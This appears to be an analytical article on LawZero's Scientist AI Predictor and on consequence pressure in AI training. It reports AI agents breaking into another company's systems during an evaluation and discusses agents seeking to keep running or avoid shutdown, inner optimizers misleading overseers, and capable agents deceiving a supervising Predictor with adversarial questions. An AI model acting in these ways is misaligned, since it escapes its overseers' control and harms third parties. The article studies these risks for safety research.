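The result of the consequence test depends on where the answers come from, so a fixed answer key can pass whether the developer maximizes expected reward or the log marginal likelihood. This is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result.

Suppose a model publishes forecasts of whether a bank will fail this month. If it forecasts a 5% chance, the bank fails 5% of the time. If it forecasts a 99% chance, frightened depositors withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. Both forecasts are accurate. But if each is scored by the log-probability it gave to what happened, the average score is −0.20 for the 5% forecast and −0.06 for the 99% forecast, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training on the results of published forecasts would therefore favor the forecast that causes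 the bank to fail.

Latent-variable training creates the same pressure toward outcomes if $y$ is the live result, because it also raises the log-probability of what happened. Training on an archive of past bank failures removes this pressure for both objectives, because no forecast can change the archived results.

A fixed answer key doesn't remove consequence pressure if the model can act before it answers. Lu and Bengio also describe a cybersecurity evaluation in which OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, although the grader only checked whether they had submitted the right codes. Training on such a setup could reinforce every action in an attempt that ended with the right code, including the break-in. Human raters can create consequence pressure even when the model has no tools, because the reward depends on how an output affects a person. A developer can also introduce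 this pressure after training by keeping whichever version of the model users respond to best.

### Why a fixed key may not be enough

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who worked on GFlowNet fine-tuning with Hu and colleagues, thinks training on checkable answers contributes to misbehavior anyway. In September 2026, after several serious incidents involving AI agents, his *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traced the behavior to two stages of training.

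The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate text written by people pursuing goals. The second is reinforcement learning, which Bengio divides into reasoning on problems with checkable answers, "agentic training" on tasks in the outside world, and "alignment training" on what human raters approve of. Afterward, the system keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming. Bengio therefore suggests predicting what more capable agents will do by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. For example, such an agent would try to keep running, because that helps with almost any goal. Bengio offers these explanations as hypotheses.

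If they are right, training a model to score well against a fixed answer key could produce a habit of pursuing goals that becomes dangerous once the model has tools. A posterior sampler weakens that pressure but keeps what the model learned by imitation, because its prior is a pretrained language model. If some of the model's rationales express a wish to avoid being shut down, and these reach the right answer as often as the others, exact posterior sampling would leave them as common as they were in the prior. Removing goals learned by imitation requires changing the data or the prior.

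### The Scientist AI Predictor

The most developed safety case for posterior inference comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, is built around a *Predictor* that estimates probabilities and has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the argument for its safety.

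The Predictor works with statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". For a statement $y$ and a context $x$, it estimates

$$Q(y \mid x) \approx P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

where $P_0$ is a prior over possible worlds, $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records, and $P_n$ is the resulting posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such a Predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the class of models it can represent, but not on what the answers would bring about. An honest Predictor can still be wrong.

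#### "Someone claimed X" and "X"

Before training, a process called *epistemic contextualization* rewrites every source as a record of something observed. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as observed facts. Everything else becomes a record of what a particular source said at a particular time. If an advertisement says that a supplement cures arthritis in two weeks, the record states only that the seller claimed this.

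Whether the claim is true becomes a separate, latent statement. Suppose that before seeing the advertisement, the Predictor gives the cure a probability of 0.1%. Sellers of a working supplement would make the claim 90% of the time, and sellers of a useless one 30% of the time. After the advertisement, the probability that the cure works is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.9}{0.001 \times 0.9 + 0.999 \times 0.3} \approx 0.3\%.$$

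When the latent variable was a thought leading to the seller's sentence, the posterior favored a false explanation of how the supplement worked. Here the Predictor has to explain why a seller would write the sentence, and a seller is nearly as likely to write it about a useless supplement as about a working one.

This is an appealing way to handle false training text, but it depends on the rewriting. Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but do not provide a completed algorithm for it. They also assume that with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will usually include facts about the world as well as facts about other people's claims.

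#### The Explainer

The Predictor can answer immediately or with help from an *Explainer*, a second model that proposes latent statements relevant to the question. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture follows from some axioms, for instance, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch. The Predictor judges how likely the proposed statements are to be true, then estimates the answer in light of them. Averaging over $K$ sets of proposed statements gives

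$$Q(y \mid x) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(y \mid x, z^{(k)}),$$

where $z^{(k)}$ contains the $k$th set of statements together with truth values sampled from the Predictor. Whenever a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its proposals. This trains the Predictor to judge claims in areas such as politics or fashion, where the data may contain few established facts.

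The Explainer is a proposal distribution, and Bengio and colleagues compare its output to the chains of thought in STaR and GFlowNet fine-tuning. But for a rationale, $p(z \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the model generated that text, given that it reached the answer, whereas the Predictor estimates the probability that a latent statement is true. A posterior sampler can frequently produce a false rationale because it is natural and leads to the right answer, while an accurate Predictor would give the same statement a low probability.

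The proposal is also much further from practice than the methods in the table. Bengio and colleagues specify only that the training loss must equal zero when the Predictor matches the posterior and be positive otherwise. They report no experiments. Their Predictor does not start from a pretrained language model, because such a model has already learned from uncontextualized text. They suggest fine-tuning an existing model on contextualized data as a preliminary test.

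### Consequence-invariance

The second main requirement is that training be *consequence-invariant*. The loss, the update rule and the choice of which version to keep must not favor a Predictor because of the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. The Predictor may still learn to forecast those effects. If developers later observe the effects, they may add them as ordinary records to the dataset for a new training run, but may not use them to reward the current Predictor.

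To make the idea precise, Bengio and colleagues consider ways of rearranging possible futures. A rearrangement $\sigma$ counts if it leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if every such rearrangement leaves its answers unchanged:

$$Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = Q(y \mid x).$$

The exact posterior has this property. The data lie in the past, so $\sigma$ does not change them, and therefore

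$$P_n(\sigma y \mid \sigma x) = \frac{P_0(\sigma y, \sigma x, D_n)}{P_0(\sigma x, D_n)} = \frac{P_0(y, x, D_n)}{P_0(x, D_n)} = P_n(y \mid x).$$

#### The random walk

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a marker on a number line that moves one step left or right at a time. The Predictor outputs a probability that the next step goes right. If this probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, the marker moves right with exactly that probability. Every prediction in this range is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer one over another.

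A Predictor could use this freedom to steer the marker. Suppose it announces 3/4 when the marker is left of position 10, 1/4 when it is right of position 10, and 1/2 when it is at position 10. In the long run, the marker spends about 93% of its time within two steps of position 10, and all the forecasts are accurate.

Swapping left and right is a rearrangement that preserves the prior in this example, so a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

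$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) = 1 - Q(\text{right} \mid -z),$$

where $z$ is the marker's position. The steering Predictor announces 3/4 at position 5, so it would have to announce 1/4 at position −5. It announces 3/4 there too, and so breaks the rule. A Predictor that always announces 1/2 satisfies it.

However, a Predictor that pushes the marker toward position 0 from both sides also satisfies the rule, because 0 is its own mirror image. More generally, the protection depends on how many equally probable alternatives an outcome has. If the positions form a circle and the starting point is random, all positions are equivalent, and an invariant Predictor cannot steer toward any of them. But a bank failure or a coup has no obvious counterpart of exactly equal probability. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both limits but do not analyze how much protection the condition gives outside such examples.

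A partly trained Predictor would rarely satisfy the condition exactly, because its errors could be lopsided. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the training process. An update must be as likely to turn one Predictor into another as it is to turn the first one's mirror image into the second one's mirror image. They admit that this is hard to check from a model's behavior.

STaR, posterior sampling and reinforcement learning on a fixed answer key can meet the informal requirement if the models do nothing but write text during training and developers do not choose between versions based on their effects in use. This does not show that they meet the formal condition, which also covers how each update changes a model's predictions about the future.

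### The bound on dangerous Predictors

Nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so any real Predictor will make errors, and some patterns of error could be dangerous. The central theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that training produces a Predictor with one of these dangerous patterns.

In Scientist AI, separate code called a *scaffold* makes plans and takes actions. Before releasing an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of a specified harm $H$, compared with giving no answer. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the guardrail withholds the answer. (The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ is $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.7.) A Predictor is *dangerous* if deploying it behind this guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$, computed under the exact posterior, by more than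 a second threshold, $A_{\text{safe}}$.

Bengio and colleagues then group Predictors into narrow bands with about the same training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the Predictors come from random initialization. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is a limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. At every step of training,

$$\Pr(\text{the Predictor is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}.$$

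Within each band, the share of dangerous Predictors after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$, so the average over all the bands cannot be higher. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ is one in a trillion and training can multiply it by 1,000, the bound is one in a billion, but if training can multiply it by a trillion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that $C_{\text{bad}}$ and $R_{\text{shell}}$ are both small.

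#### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

The argument for a small $R_{\text{shell}}$ is that serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a Predictor that screens a mental-health chatbot's replies. To cause severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $10^{-20000}$.

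The result of that calculation depends almost entirely on assuming that the mistakes are independent. Bengio and colleagues offer the calculation only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But neural networks generalize, so a Predictor that wrongly approves one harmful reply will tend to approve similar ones. If a single learned error, such as treating constant reassurance as always harmless, caused all 10,000 mistakes, the share could be close to 1%. The appendix acknowledges that harmful errors could be much less rare if they lie in directions that change many predictions but hardly affect the loss.

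The argument that $C_{\text{bad}}$ is small relies on consequence-invariance. Without a reward for causing harm, training does not directly favor dangerous Predictors. It could favor them only by accident, for example if the internal features that make them dangerous also helped with prediction. This is plausible, but an accidental correlation could still be strong. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for such a correlation by checking whether gradients or other quantities visible during training can be used to identify dangerous Predictors among those with equal loss.

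Neither number can be computed directly in practice. Finding many dangerous Predictors within a narrow band would refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. A randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss, so simple sampling would miss the bands that matter most for a trained system. Bengio and colleagues mention methods from statistical physics that might help to estimate the shares. LawZero's press release *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the chance of producing a dangerous system as extremely small under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem gives no figure for that chance.

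#### A guardrail also has to add up

The safety case also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if the Predictor matched the posterior exactly. Checking each answer separately does not guarantee this. Suppose the threshold $\alpha$ is 0.1, and 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a harm by 0.05. The guardrail releases them all. If their effects add up, the probability of the harm rises from an initial 1% to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the guardrail's adequacy over a whole deployment as a separate condition, which developers must check or assume.

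With that condition and enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior and so becomes as safe as the posterior. This argument is simpler and doesn't need the bound. The bound covers the time before the Predictor gets close to the posterior, which in practice could be the system's entire lifetime.

### Objections and replies

#### Inner optimizers

Training a network for one objective can produce an *inner optimizer*, a process within the network that optimizes for a different objective. An inner optimizer in the Predictor could give good answers to most questions but misleading ones about safety. Bengio and colleagues reply that the exact posterior is safe if the guardrail is adequate, and that before training reaches it, a Predictor would be dangerous only if its errors followed a rare pattern, regardless of their cause.

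This reply is weakest for an inner optimizer, the case that worries people most. An inner optimizer would be a single mechanism that coordinates many errors, so treating the errors as independent would greatly underestimate how often they occur together. The bound still applies, but it would be reassuring only if $R_{\text{shell}}$ were measured or proven to be small.

A related worry is that accurate prediction is itself a goal, so a capable system might try to make the world easier to predict. The reply to this worry is stronger because the dataset is fixed during training, so changing the world would not reduce the loss on it.

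#### Self-fulfilling predictions

The bank in the earlier example has two accurate forecasts, 5% and 99%. To handle such cases, the Predictor treats the release of a forecast as an intervention in the world. A forecast $q$ is consistent if the Predictor would still give it after taking its release into account:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)\big).$$

Both forecasts satisfy this equation. The scaffold chooses between them using an explicit rule that people can inspect, such as preferring the forecast with the lower probability of harm. If no forecast is consistent, the scaffold can release one that is nearly consistent.

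This prevents what happened in the bank example, where live results rewarded the alarming forecast. It also means the complete system chooses between outcomes, so its safety depends on the scaffold's rule. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of scaffolds that act as agents for later work.

#### Beliefs the model cannot put into words

A model could have internal information that never appears in its answers, and getting the model to report it is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Explainer has to state its reasons in ordinary language and the Predictor has to assign each one a probability. An argument that does not support its conclusion would then lead to inconsistent probabilities, which the training loss penalizes.

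Checking whether the probabilities are consistent can expose a bad argument, but a valid argument may still be unfaithful. A model that has memorized that 16/64 is 1/4 can write a valid division by 16 that it did not use, and all the probabilities will agree. Bengio and colleagues accept that some beliefs may never appear in the Explainer's statements, and argue that the safety bound does not require them to. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that such a system might withhold knowledge but would not lie. That claim is about a system close to the posterior, but a partly trained Predictor could still be confident and wrong.

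#### A scheming agent as the explanation

The Explainer might attribute some of the data to a hidden agent manipulating events. Bengio and colleagues point out that a posterior can include the hypothesis of a malicious agent without behaving like one, just as a detective can suspect a murderer without becoming one. If this hypothesis became probable, people could see it in the explanations. The Predictor would also assign a higher probability to harm, so the guardrail would withhold more answers.

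The reply is convincing when an agent's plans would raise the predicted probability of harm, but less so when somebody tampers with the data to make a harmful action look safe. The analysis excludes that case by requiring that nobody select the data or design the prior to steer the Predictor.

#### Dependence on the prior and the data

Even an exact posterior is limited by its prior and data. If the dataset contains almost nothing about a new chemical, a Predictor that matches the posterior exactly could still give the chemical's most serious hazard a low probability. The guardrail and the definition of a dangerous Predictor both rely on that posterior, so the theorem would not count the resulting harm as a failure. Bengio and colleagues recommend withholding answers when uncertainty is large, but they do not settle whether a Predictor trained on a finite dataset would be uncertain where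 its predictions are unreliable.

Someone also has to define the harm $H$. Bengio and colleagues concede that writing a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that theirs can be less exact because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use $H$, and training never optimizes for it. The theorem does not cover misuse by people, ordinary mistakes, or interactions between several Predictors.

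### Outside criticism and progress

*Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (Wiblin, 2026), the introduction to an interview, reports that critics doubt Scientist AI would be technically solid in practice. They also argue that it may arrive too late to matter, because frontier models are advancing so fast and are so expensive to match. The theorem addresses neither concern.

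Others object that science requires experiments, because data alone often cannot show whether one thing causes another. Bengio and colleagues would let the scaffold use search, simulations and other tools, and give the results to the Predictor as evidence. The Predictor could then learn from experiments without being rewarded for their effects, but people or the scaffold would still have to choose the experiments.

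A highly capable agent might also deceive a less capable Predictor meant to supervise it. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualization to help, because it turns an instruction hidden in a document into a record that somebody wrote that instruction. But their safety argument does not cover adversarial questions, which an agent trying to get past this supervision would have good reason to produce.

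Commercial practice could also reintroduce consequence pressure. Bengio and colleagues rule out letting the results of deployment influence the selection of future Predictors, but a company would normally drop versions that customers disliked and develop the ones they kept paying for. Strict consequence-invariance would therefore have to apply to managers' decisions as well as the training code.

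No trained Predictor or detailed technical rebuttal of the theorem seems to have appeared since July 2026. LawZero's research page did not list a trained Predictor in late November, but it also omitted the safety paper, so the Predictor's absence from the page is weak evidence that none exists. In September, Lu and Bengio still referred to Scientist AI's "design requirements". They presented the Predictor as one layer of protection alongside access controls, independent checks and monitoring. If an agent proposed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate the chance that the patch would fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and other controls would help decide whether to install it.

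Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany to develop the system. The money will pay for more researchers, computing infrastructure and an office in Berlin, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reported that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.
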